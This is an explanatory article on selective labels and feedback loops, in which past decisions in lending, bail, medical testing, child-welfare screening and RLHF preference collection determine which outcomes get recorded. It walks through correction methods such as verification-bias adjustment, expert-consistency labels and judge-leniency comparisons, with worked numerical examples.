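# Selective labels and feedback loops when training data reflects past model decisions

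## How a model's decisions shape its own training data

A machine-learning model that guides decisions also helps produce the data used to train later models. Engineers train the model on past cases with known outcomes, an organisation acts on its predictions, and those actions determine what the next batch of records contains. Standard training methods assume that the recorded cases resemble the ones the model will be used on. That assumption tends to fail here, and the failure is hard to spot because a case with no recorded outcome cannot show up as an error.

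Researchers study the problem under two names. *Selective labels* are outcomes that an organisation records only for the cases an earlier decision let through. *Performative prediction* is prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it is later applied to.

A lender uses a scoring model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, based on the income, debts and credit history they report, and grants loans to those whose scores are good enough. Months or years later it finds out which borrowers repaid, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalyses the files of a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000. Of the 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted. The bank has application forms but no repayment history for the other 5,780 applicants, and any new model has to be built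 from these incomplete records.

Lenders can use old loan data to test a stricter lending rule, but not a more generous one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

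Chatbot developers face a similar gap. To find out which answers people prefer, a developer typically has the current model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person to pick the better one. Those choices help train the next version. But people can only compare answers the model wrote, so if it almost never produces a certain kind of excellent answer, almost nobody gets to judge one. The updated version then writes the answers for the next round of comparisons.

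The other standard examples come from courts and hospitals. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and used bail as its main case, because a court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. In medicine, a label often exists only if the patient was tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) uses emergency-department data in which 2,157 patients have a coronary diagnosis because they underwent cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure that shows the state of the coronary arteries. Another 42,671 patients had neither that procedure nor a stress test, so they have no coronary diagnosis.

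| Setting | Decision | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Grant or refuse a loan | Repayment or default by borrowers | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Bail | Release or detain before trial | Whether released defendants came to court | Whether detained defendants would have come |
| Medical testing | Order a test or not | Diagnoses of tested patients | Diagnoses of untested patients |
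| Chatbot | Which responses the model generates for comparison | Judges' preferences between those responses | Preferences about responses it did not generate |

### Features, outcomes and missing labels

In all of these settings, *X* stands for the recorded features of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts. *Y* is the outcome of interest, and *O* equals 1 if *Y* is observed and 0 if it is not. In lending, *Y* is whether the applicant would repay if given the loan, so refused applicants also have a *Y*, but it is unobserved.

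*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the loop using a lender. The lender publishes a model, and the population responds with applicants, each with features *X* and an outcome *Y*. The lender sees *X*, computes a score, and sets *O* = 1 if the score reaches a threshold. It sees *Y* only for applicants with *O* = 1. Then it fits another model and the sequence repeats.

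The *propensity* of a case is the probability that a case with its features has its outcome observed:

e(x) = P(O = 1 | X = x)

The propensity e(x) determines how far the labelled data depart from the full population. If p(x) is the share of applicants with features x, their share of the labelled data is proportional to p(x) · e(x). For example, if two kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender accepts 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the labelled data will contain nine of the first for every one of the second.

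A propensity of zero is a worse problem than that imbalance. *Overlap* is the condition that every relevant kind of case has some chance of being observed, so that e(x) > 0 throughout. A fixed threshold violates this condition because e(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Bücker also examines the US online lender Lending Club, which in 2014 funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications. The lowest credit score among the funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had scores below that. The repayment data therefore include no borrowers with a score of 600, and any prediction for such a person extrapolates from people with higher scores.

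Rules can have the same effect as thresholds. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, so courts never see how they would behave if released. The problem also arises in decisions that are not about people. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an AI system in which one component decides which candidate interactions run. If that component scores a candidate too low, the candidate never runs, so there is no outcome to correct the score. Randomizing among the candidates that pass the cutoff does not reveal the outcomes of those below it.

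Overlap concerns which cases can get a label at all. A separate question is whether the labelled cases differ from the unlabelled ones in ways that *X* does not capture. Labels are *missing at random* when, among cases with the same *X*, the chance of observing the label does not depend on what the label is:

P(O = 1 | X, Y) = P(O = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the lender's decisions don't have to be random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that always follows its scorecard and uses no outside information. Acceptance then depends only on the applicant's features, *X*, so once the lender knows those features, knowing that the applicant was accepted doesn't help predict repayment.

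Labels are *missing not at random* when whether a label is missing depends on the label itself, even after allowing for everything recorded. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who overrules the scorecard and rejects an applicant because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, that does not appear in *X*. The officer doesn't need to know who would default for this to happen, because the judgment is related to default and missing from the data. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants look identical on file, and 100 of them would default. The officer finds court judgments against 100 of the 1,000 and refuses them, and 40 of those 100 would have defaulted. The remaining 900 borrowers have 60 defaults, so a model fitted to their records will predict a default rate of 6.7% for a group whose true rate is 10%. Adding more loans granted in the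 same way will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it.

Either condition can hold without the other. A rigid scorecard gives labels that are missing at random but no overlap. An officer with wide discretion may approve some applicants of every recorded kind, which gives overlap, but choose among them on unrecorded grounds, so the labels may not be missing at random. Usage in the literature is looser. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* calls its labels missing not at random because observation depends on the predictor's estimate. But if that estimate uses only *X*, the labels are missing at random by the definition above, and the problem is the lack of overlap.

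A lender usually cannot tell from its own files which situation it is in, because it did not record the facts that would settle the question. Old data can also change category. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that if a privacy law forbids a lender to keep using a feature that an earlier scorecard relied on, past acceptances will depend on something outside the current *X*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from bail cases, where the unrecorded fact may be just a judge's impression of the defendant's demeanour.

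In the heart data, models trained on tested patients did worse than guessing on untested ones. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on the electrocardiograms (ECGs) of catheterized patients to predict who would go on to have a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, judged by major cardiac events within 30 days, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, so they tended to rank patients in the wrong order. The proposed explanation is that doctors send some patients with unremarkable ECGs for catheterization because of symptoms or blood tests, which the models do not see, so an unremarkable ECG can go along with disease among tested patients.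 The comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no coronary diagnosis, and the researchers had to use a substitute outcome. However, random noise in that outcome would pull a score towards 0.5, not below it.

### Hiding an outcome and changing it

In the examples so far, the decision only affects whether *Y* is recorded, but a decision can also change *Y* itself. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, show both effects in lending. A bank that refuses risky applicants has data only on approved loans. If it instead lends to them at a higher interest rate, it sees every outcome, but the higher payments may cause some borrowers to default, which then seems to confirm the original prediction.

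Acting on a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. Some hospitals use a model to estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and give follow-up care to those it flags. If the care works, fewer of them return. Even if the hospital tracks every patient, its data will then make the flagged patients look safer than they would have been without the care. Deployment can also change the population a model is applied to. Loan applicants who learn what a score rewards may change their features to improve it, sometimes without becoming more likely to repay.

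A model's decisions can both hide outcomes and change them, and a complete record of outcomes would fix only the first problem. Suppose a lender whose decisions only hid outcomes could learn *Y* for everyone it refused. It would then have the data it needed to fit a sound model. But if its decisions also changed outcomes, a complete record under today's model would still not show how people would behave under tomorrow's. Whether repeated retraining then settles on a stable model depends on how strongly the population responds.

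Either effect can occur alone. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which the population does not react to the model, yet refitting to accepted cases still goes as far wrong as the range of permitted models allows. The hospital that tracks every patient is missing no outcomes, but its model affects the outcomes it records.

A single decision can both cause an outcome and hide what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies patients in hospital after cardiac arrest. When doctors expect no recovery, they and the family may withdraw life support. Death follows, so no one can observe whether the patient would have regained consciousness. The outcome was indeterminate for 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, including some whose course was cut short by another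 event, such as organ failure. A model trained with all of these patients labeled as failures to recover largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment.

Bail files have the same problem. A detained defendant cannot skip the hearing, so the file may record an appearance that reflects the detention rather than the defendant's reliability, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes. If *Y* means "would come to court if released", such a case has *O* = 0, even though the file records an appearance.

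### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for training chatbots to give responses that people prefer. It treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) breaks the method into three steps: collecting preferences, training a reward model and training the policy.

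The developer usually starts with a model already trained somewhat on example answers. For each prompt, the developer samples two responses, a and b, from this model, and a judge picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the verdict make up one entry in the *preference data*.

Next the developer trains a *reward model*, usually another language model adapted to output a number, to give each response a score R. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

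P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a scores one point higher than b, the judge should prefer a about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the verdicts in the data. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change any probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The comparisons therefore indicate which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good.

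The finished reward model will score any text at all, including responses quite unlike those the judges compared. In the last step the developer uses these scores to train the policy, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity to maximize has a deduction built in:

R(a) − β · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

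Here π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives response a, and π_ref(a) is the probability under a reference policy, normally the one from which training started. The average of the logarithm over responses generated by the current policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name *KL penalty*. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy receives a penalty of 2.3β, since 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. Wolf and colleagues use β = 0.0001, which makes this penalty very small.

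The penalty matters because the judges saw only responses from the earlier policy, so the reward model's scores for very different responses are guesses. Training that goes too far can lead to overoptimization, where a higher score no longer means a better response. One remedy is *iterated RLHF*. In round k, the developer samples new pairs of responses from the round k − 1 policy, collects new verdicts, and trains both the reward model and the policy again.

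In the earlier notation, *X* is a prompt together with a pair of responses, *Y* is the verdict a judge would give, and *O* = 1 if the developer draws that pair and shows it to a judge. The policy itself determines the propensity. If it gives a response a probability of one in a million, a pair of draws will include that response about twice in a million tries, and a developer who sampled 10,000 pairs for this one prompt would have only about a 2% chance of seeing it. Overlap may technically hold, because the probability is above zero, but be useless in practice.

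The developer has an advantage over the lender because it can compute how likely each response was to be sampled, and the sampling does not depend directly on what a judge would think. As long as judges rate every pair they receive, verdicts are missing at random given the prompt and the text. But each update changes which responses the policy produces, so the mix of cases shifts from round to round even if a judge's verdict on any particular pair would stay the same.

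## Outcomes observed only for accepted cases

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same income, debts and credit history on file. A loan officer meets them and lends to the 500 who show some sign of steady income that the form doesn't record, such as a long-standing job. Of these, 450 (90%) repay. The officer turns down the other 500. Only 250 of them would have repaid, but the lender can't observe this because they never received loans.

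Among accepted applicants with one kind of file, 90% repaid, so a model trained on them predicts 90% for everyone with that file. That prediction is correct for the people the officer approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that such a model estimates how likely a good outcome is for someone whom a human has already judged likely to have one. If the lender replaces the officer with the model, all 1,000 applicants get the same high score, so the lender accepts them all and expects 100 defaults. It gets 300, with 50 from the group the officer would have approved and 250 from the group the officer would have refused.

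Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes in labelled cases kept out of training doesn't help here, because those cases also come from the 500 people the officer approved. If the lender keeps back 100 of them, about 90 will have repaid, and the prediction will look perfect.

The test can even make the worse of two models look better. Suppose another model predicts 70%, which is the true rate across all 1,000 applicants. The lender compares the two by Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. On accepted applicants the 90% model scores 0.09 and the 70% model 0.13, so the lender picks the 90% model. On all applicants the 90% model would score 0.25 and the 70% model 0.21.

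The lender could not find the mistake by analyzing its files more closely. It would have the same records if the officer had chosen at random and the rejected applicants would also have repaid at 90%. To tell these situations apart, the lender needs outside information, such as a comparison with more lenient officers or a known repayment rate for the whole group. For example, if it knew that 70% of all 1,000 applicants would repay, it could calculate that the rejected half would repay at 50%.

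### When experts always reject certain cases

Selective labels cause trouble even when the file contains everything loan officers consider. Labels are then missing at random, but if officers never lend to anyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no repayment records for those applicants.

Standard adjustments for an unrepresentative sample give extra weight to underrepresented cases. If officers approve one in ten applicants of some kind, each approved applicant counts ten times, to represent the nine others as well. If they approve none, there is nobody to weight, and the model has to extrapolate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is common, because experts are most consistent about the cases they find easy. The most obvious refusals therefore never reach the training data.

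The paper's remedy is to use the experts' consistency as information. The developer first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. Selective labels don't affect this step because the records include a decision for every case. The developer then selects the cases with a very low predicted chance of acceptance (below 5% in the experiments) and adds them to the training data, labeled with the outcome that the experts' decisions imply. A lender, for example, would add the applicants whom loan officers almost always refuse and label them as defaulters. Accepted cases keep their real outcomes, and weighting can address the remaining imbalance.

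De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova tried this on the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. The outcome, whether the child is placed outside the home within 730 days, is known only for the reports they pass on. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables each. On the real records, the added labels did not change how well the model ranked cases overall, probably because workers were almost certain to screen out only a few of the reports.

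The method did help on an altered version of the data. The researchers relabelled every case with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less as screened out, with no placement. A model trained only on observed outcomes then did badly on the full range of cases, though testing it on the investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem. Adding the experts' labels fixed it. But the relabelling had made the workers right about every such case, so the experiment shows that the method works when consistent experts are correct. It does not show whether they are correct at the hotline.

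In the follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) prove that expert labels improve the training data, provided that in cases where experts agree, their decisions match what the organisation cares about more often than the recorded outcomes do. Past decisions can't establish whether this condition holds, because the records show the same agreement whether the experts are all correct or all make the same mistake.

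Agreement takes some work to detect, since usually only one worker handles each call. If one person takes all the night calls, those decisions may be highly predictable even if no one else would agree with them. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's cases counted slightly more. They leave out cases where the prediction depends on just a few people.

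The cut-off largely determines which errors the method copies. Suppose loan officers share a prejudice and refuse 97% of applicants from one district. With a 5% cut-off, the lender labels those applicants as defaulters, and the next model learns from the prejudice as if it were repayment history. If the officers refuse 70% instead, the lender adds no such labels and still has repayment records for the other 30%. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the method as robust to this weaker bias, though only in the sense that it adds no new error.

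Hidden information has a similar effect. In the opening example, the officer accepts half of a set of identical files, so the predicted chance of acceptance is 50%. The method therefore changes nothing for those applicants, and the mistaken 90% prediction remains. De-Arteaga and colleagues also offer a more cautious variant, in which the model gives no score where experts agree and the experts decide those cases themselves. This keeps the experts' shared errors out of the model, but the experts still make them.

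### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

Medical researchers encountered this problem long before machine learning. To find out how accurate a new test is, they compare it with a definitive one, often a biopsy. Doctors are more likely to order the biopsy if the new test was positive, so a study of only biopsied patients gives a distorted estimate of the new test's accuracy, an error called *verification bias*.

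*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

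In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients with a given scan result to everyone with that result. This is valid if diagnoses are missing at random once the scan result is known. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 57% (about 67 of 117 cancers), and the corrected specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures overstated the scan's sensitivity and understated its specificity.

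Corrections on real data can be just as large. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the method to two older data sets. In the first, 650 patients had a liver scan, and 344 of them also had the definitive examination. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 89.5% to 83.6%. The second data set covers diaphanography, which shines light through the breast to look for cancer. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy, and the correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 78.8% to 29.2%.

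The diaphanography figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 13% to 45%, and the reported rates imply that it is based on only seven cancers found in patients who tested negative. According to the simulation study that supplied the scan example, corrections are inadequate when there are few such cases. This is a problem because doctors seldom biopsy patients who test negative, so they find few of these cancers.

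If doctors decide whom to biopsy using other facts about the patient as well as the test result, even the disease rate at a given test result is biased, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

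That is probably why the models in the November 2026 heart study by Schubert and colleagues ranked untested patients worse than random guessing would. Selection can cause this even if a model estimates risk perfectly among tested patients, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with unremarkable electrocardiograms (ECGs) have a form of heart disease that an ECG does not reveal. Doctors notice worrying symptoms in most of those 100 and test 80 of them. They also test 90 of the other 900. The disease is present in 80 of the 170 tested patients (47%), but in only 20 of the 830 untested ones (2.4%).

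In a second group, 1,000 patients have alarming ECGs, and 100 of them have the same hidden disease. Doctors test 90% of these patients whatever their symptoms, so the rate among those tested stays at 10%. In the labelled data, hidden disease is therefore much more common among patients with unremarkable ECGs than among those with alarming ones, although it was equally common in the two full groups. If this difference outweighs the disease that alarming ECGs do indicate, the model learns to assign a higher risk to unremarkable ECGs.

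Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the disease the model predicted. They trained new models on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had undergone coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They then applied the models to untested emergency patients at another hospital and compared the models' scores with major cardiac events over the next 30 days.

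| Diagnosis used for training | AUROC in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal | 0.310 |
| All forms of acute coronary disease together | 0.517 |

Among the tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% among the tenth with the highest. The models learned from the same selected patients, so selection alone can't explain why one ranking stayed correct and another reversed. It also mattered whether an ECG can show the disease. In the researchers' simulations, too, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and the model's inputs didn't fully show the disease. Weighting the tested patients by their ECGs left the simulated AUROC unchanged at 0.378, while weighting that also used the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638.

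Predicting only the visible forms of disease is a workable solution, but it requires labels that distinguish visible from invisible forms, and patients with invisible forms still need another test.

Another approach uses a fact about the whole population. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) estimates breast cancer risk for 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a health research database. About 51% of the women had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with cancer. In the paper's model, each woman's risk depends on recorded features and on something unrecorded, such as pain that a doctor might notice, and the chance of a test rises with that risk.

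Many different risks for the untested women would fit these records, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. First, they set the overall cancer rate at 2%, based on published statistics. If 3% of the tested half have cancer, then about 1% of the untested half must have it. The same arithmetic would have revealed the lender's mistake. Second, they assume doctors and patients have enough expertise that some features, such as height, affect who gets tested only through their effect on cancer risk.

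Including the overall cancer rate of 2% changed the model's estimate of how risk varies with age. Britain invites women for routine screening from age 50, so those who have a mammogram earlier tend to have unusual reasons for it. Without the 2% figure, the model estimated that cancer risk first rises and then falls with age, which contradicts the medical evidence. The false decline disappeared when the figure was included.

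Balachandar and colleagues also checked the model on untested women who returned for a later visit. Of those in the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The ranking therefore held for untested women, unlike the heart models' ranking, which had reversed. The model's performance was modest, with an AUROC of 0.63, and the women who returned may differ from those who did not.

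### Expert guesses at outcomes nobody can see

In their August 2026 study, Shen and colleagues used expert estimates for the cardiac-arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe. Three to five experts read a summary of each patient's case and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued, choosing from seven bands that ranged from no chance to more than 50%. The researchers then converted the bands to probabilities and averaged them.

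This approach has an advantage over learning from expert consistency because the experts answered the question directly, while the earlier method has to infer their view from their decisions. Disagreement between the experts also shows up in the average. Shen and colleagues measure accuracy against real outcomes for the 1,068 patients who have them, and separately measure closeness to the experts' estimates for the rest.

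| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately fitted to expert guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly fitted to expert guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three networks rank patients with known outcomes about equally well, as measured by AUROC, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have no reason to prefer one. But the first network's probabilities differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the third's by only 5, so families would receive very different probabilities depending on the network.

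Networks that match the experts more closely predict outcomes much less accurately. Of the patients with known outcomes, 726 (68%) recovered. Predicting 68% for each of these patients would give a Brier score of about 0.22, and even the moderately fitted network does slightly worse than that. The strongly fitted network does far worse because it lowers the predictions for patients who in fact recovered.

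It is also unclear whether the experts are right about the other patients. Most of their ratings fell in the two lowest bands, which cover chances of 1% or less. Those ratings may be accurate, since these patients were generally in worse condition. But experts form their expectations partly from past patients, some of whom died because doctors had expected them to. If the ratings are too pessimistic, a model fitted to them will repeat the error in its predicted probabilities. Shen and colleagues treat the ratings as a record of expert belief and leave the choice of trade-off to the people who would use the model.

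### Why measured fairness depends on who was selected

The missing outcomes also affect checks on whether a model treats groups differently. For example, a hypothetical lender's model gives every applicant a default risk of either 5% or 25%. In a poor district, half of the applicants are in the 25% group, so the average predicted risk is 15%. In a richer district, a fifth are in that group, so the average is 9%. The lender funds only applicants with a 5% risk, so an auditor who looks only at funded loans finds an average of 5% in both districts and sees no disparity.

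*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studies this with 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In 44.9% of cases, the bank approved the loan and the applicant took it up, and 2.0% of these funded loans defaulted within five months. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of all applicants but 19.7% of funded applicants. The paper measures disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest.

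Since nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the real data. They then tested each model twice, on all applicants and on the funded ones alone. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparity for every method. It also made the models trained only on funded loans look more accurate than they were.

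The simulated decisions depended only on recorded features, so the experiment did not include officers who act on unrecorded facts, such as an applicant's steady job. Coston and colleagues also assume that decisions depend only on recorded features, along with overlap, in their method for estimating disparities across all applicants. If officers use unrecorded facts differently for different groups, the corrected disparity can also be wrong.

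The paper's other case study uses records from Broward County, Florida, to audit COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The average score was 0.194 higher for Black defendants than for white ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among simple alternative models with nearly the same accuracy, the gap was at most 0.120. But the data include neither features nor outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, so the researchers could not correct the audit for selection.

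## Judging a model by comparing human decision-makers

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and many courts assign cases to them roughly at random. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for the kinds of people a stricter judge would have detained. These records show how similar people behaved after release, though not what any particular detained defendant would have done. The comparison helps even when judges rely on things that aren't in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court.

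### The contraction method

*The Selective Labels Problem* turned this idea into a test called *contraction*, which compares a model with human decision-makers at the same release rate. Matching the rates matters because anyone can reduce missed court dates by detaining more people.

In a hypothetical example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 700 defendants and the lenient judge releases 900. A failure is a released defendant who does not return to court.

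The analyst starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, because all of their outcomes are known. A model trained on other cases ranks the 900 by risk. The analyst then removes the 200 with the highest predicted risk, treating them as detained. That leaves 700 releases out of 1,000 cases, the same as the strict judge, and the analyst compares the failures in the two groups.

| Who decides | Cases | Released | Failures | Failures per 100 released |
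|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 20.0 |
| Strict judge | 1,000 | 700 | 105 | 15.0 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 12.9 |

The model does better than the strict judge here. A model with no skill would do worse, since removing 200 of the 900 at random would leave about 140 failures. But with caseloads this small, a gap of 15 failures could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs many more cases.

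Contraction only removes people from a group whose outcomes are on record, so the analyst never has to guess how a detained person would have behaved. The paper tests the method on criminal justice, health care and insurance data. In principle, it can work wherever several people make the same kind of decision about the same pool of cases.

The comparison is misleading if the judges see different kinds of defendants. Suppose the lenient judge mostly hears shoplifting cases, and only 90 of the 900 people released fail to return. Removing 200 at random would leave about 70 failures, compared with the strict judge's 105. A model that picks at random would look better than an experienced judge because the lenient judge's defendants were lower-risk to begin with.

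Contraction also cannot test a policy that releases a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judge does. If that judge releases 90%, the method cannot test a policy of releasing 95%. Comparing judges also doesn't help with any kind of defendant that every judge detains, because there are no released defendants of that kind to compare.

A less obvious limitation is that contraction leaves the lenient judge's own 100 detentions in place. It therefore tests a combination, in which a judge detains 100 people after seeing them in court and a model picks another 200 to detain based on their files. Working alone, the model might release some of the judge's 100. Suppose the 700 defendants it rates safest include 20 of them, in place of 20 people released under contraction. If 5 of the people replaced were failures, the remaining 680 include 85 failures. The 20 people the judge detained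 have unknown outcomes and could add anywhere from 0 to 20 failures, so the model alone would have between 85 and 105. Contraction's figure of 90 falls within that range, but at 105 the model would only match the strict judge.

### Estimated gains in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of comparison to study bail decisions in New York City. Their model predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, which is mainly what the study means by "crime". They rely on quasi-random assignment of cases, meaning that which judge hears a case has little to do with how risky the defendant is, even though cases are not assigned by lottery.

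In one policy simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These are estimates of what would happen if courts followed the model's ranking. Such a simulation can include releasing people whom judges detained, so it also needs estimates of how those people would have behaved. A contraction test doesn't need those estimates, so it is more reliable for showing that a model can rank defendants better than judges do, but less useful for estimating the total gain.

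Judges may also have aims besides preventing the outcome the model predicts. A judge might detain someone who would come to court but seems likely to attack a former partner. Another might release someone who may well miss a hearing, because jail would leave their children without a parent. A model's decisions could lead to better court attendance than either judge's but worse results on the other outcomes they cared about.

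Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these other aims. Every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and it was possible to achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for aims that the data measure, but not for the judge who was thinking about the children, because the data do not measure the benefit to them.

A simulation also differs from a courtroom in which judges can ignore the model's advice. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) cites several studies of algorithms that people use alongside their own judgement, which found mixed effects on both accuracy and racial disparities.

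### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction tests a finished model, but the model may have learned only from released defendants. Arnold and colleagues use differences between judges to correct the training itself.

One study uses an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone. If the court assigned this judge's cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people released would be close to the rate for all defendants. The study's data include no such judge, so the researchers estimate this rate from the judges they do have. They plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

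For example, suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and 26%, 28% and 30% of the people they release go on to commit misconduct. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 32% if everyone were released. This estimate depends on the trend staying linear past 90%. It implies that half of the people the most lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct, which cannot be confirmed from the records. The overall rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them would have, to 37%, if all of them would have.

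To train a model this way, Arnold and colleagues use linear regression, which can be fitted from certain averages without knowing each person's outcome. Some of these averages involve only features, such as the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction, and can be calculated from everyone's files. Others involve outcomes, such as the share of defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. The researchers extrapolate each of these outcome averages to full release, then calculate the model that best fits the whole population.

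Their data cover arraignments in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released either missed court or were rearrested. Some judges released 85% or more, so the extrapolation is fairly small. The researchers checked that, within the same court and period, different judges received cases with similar recorded features.

Correcting for selection reduced the model's mean squared error, calculated like the Brier score, by about 12.5% compared with a conventional model trained only on released defendants. But the researchers had to calculate this error from the same extrapolated averages, since detained defendants have no outcomes to test against. If the extrapolation is wrong, the measured improvement may be wrong too. Other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

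The correction barely changed the racial disparity. The conventional model's risk scores averaged 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same underlying misconduct potential. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) had found a related gap in release recommendations. At a 73% release rate, its algorithm recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black defendants.

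To remove the gap in risk scores, the researchers took a separate step. They estimated how much each input, such as prior convictions, differed by race among people with the same misconduct potential, and subtracted that difference. On average, the adjusted model had no gap, and its error was still 12.1% below the conventional model's. The adjusted model's legal status is unclear because the adjustment uses race explicitly.

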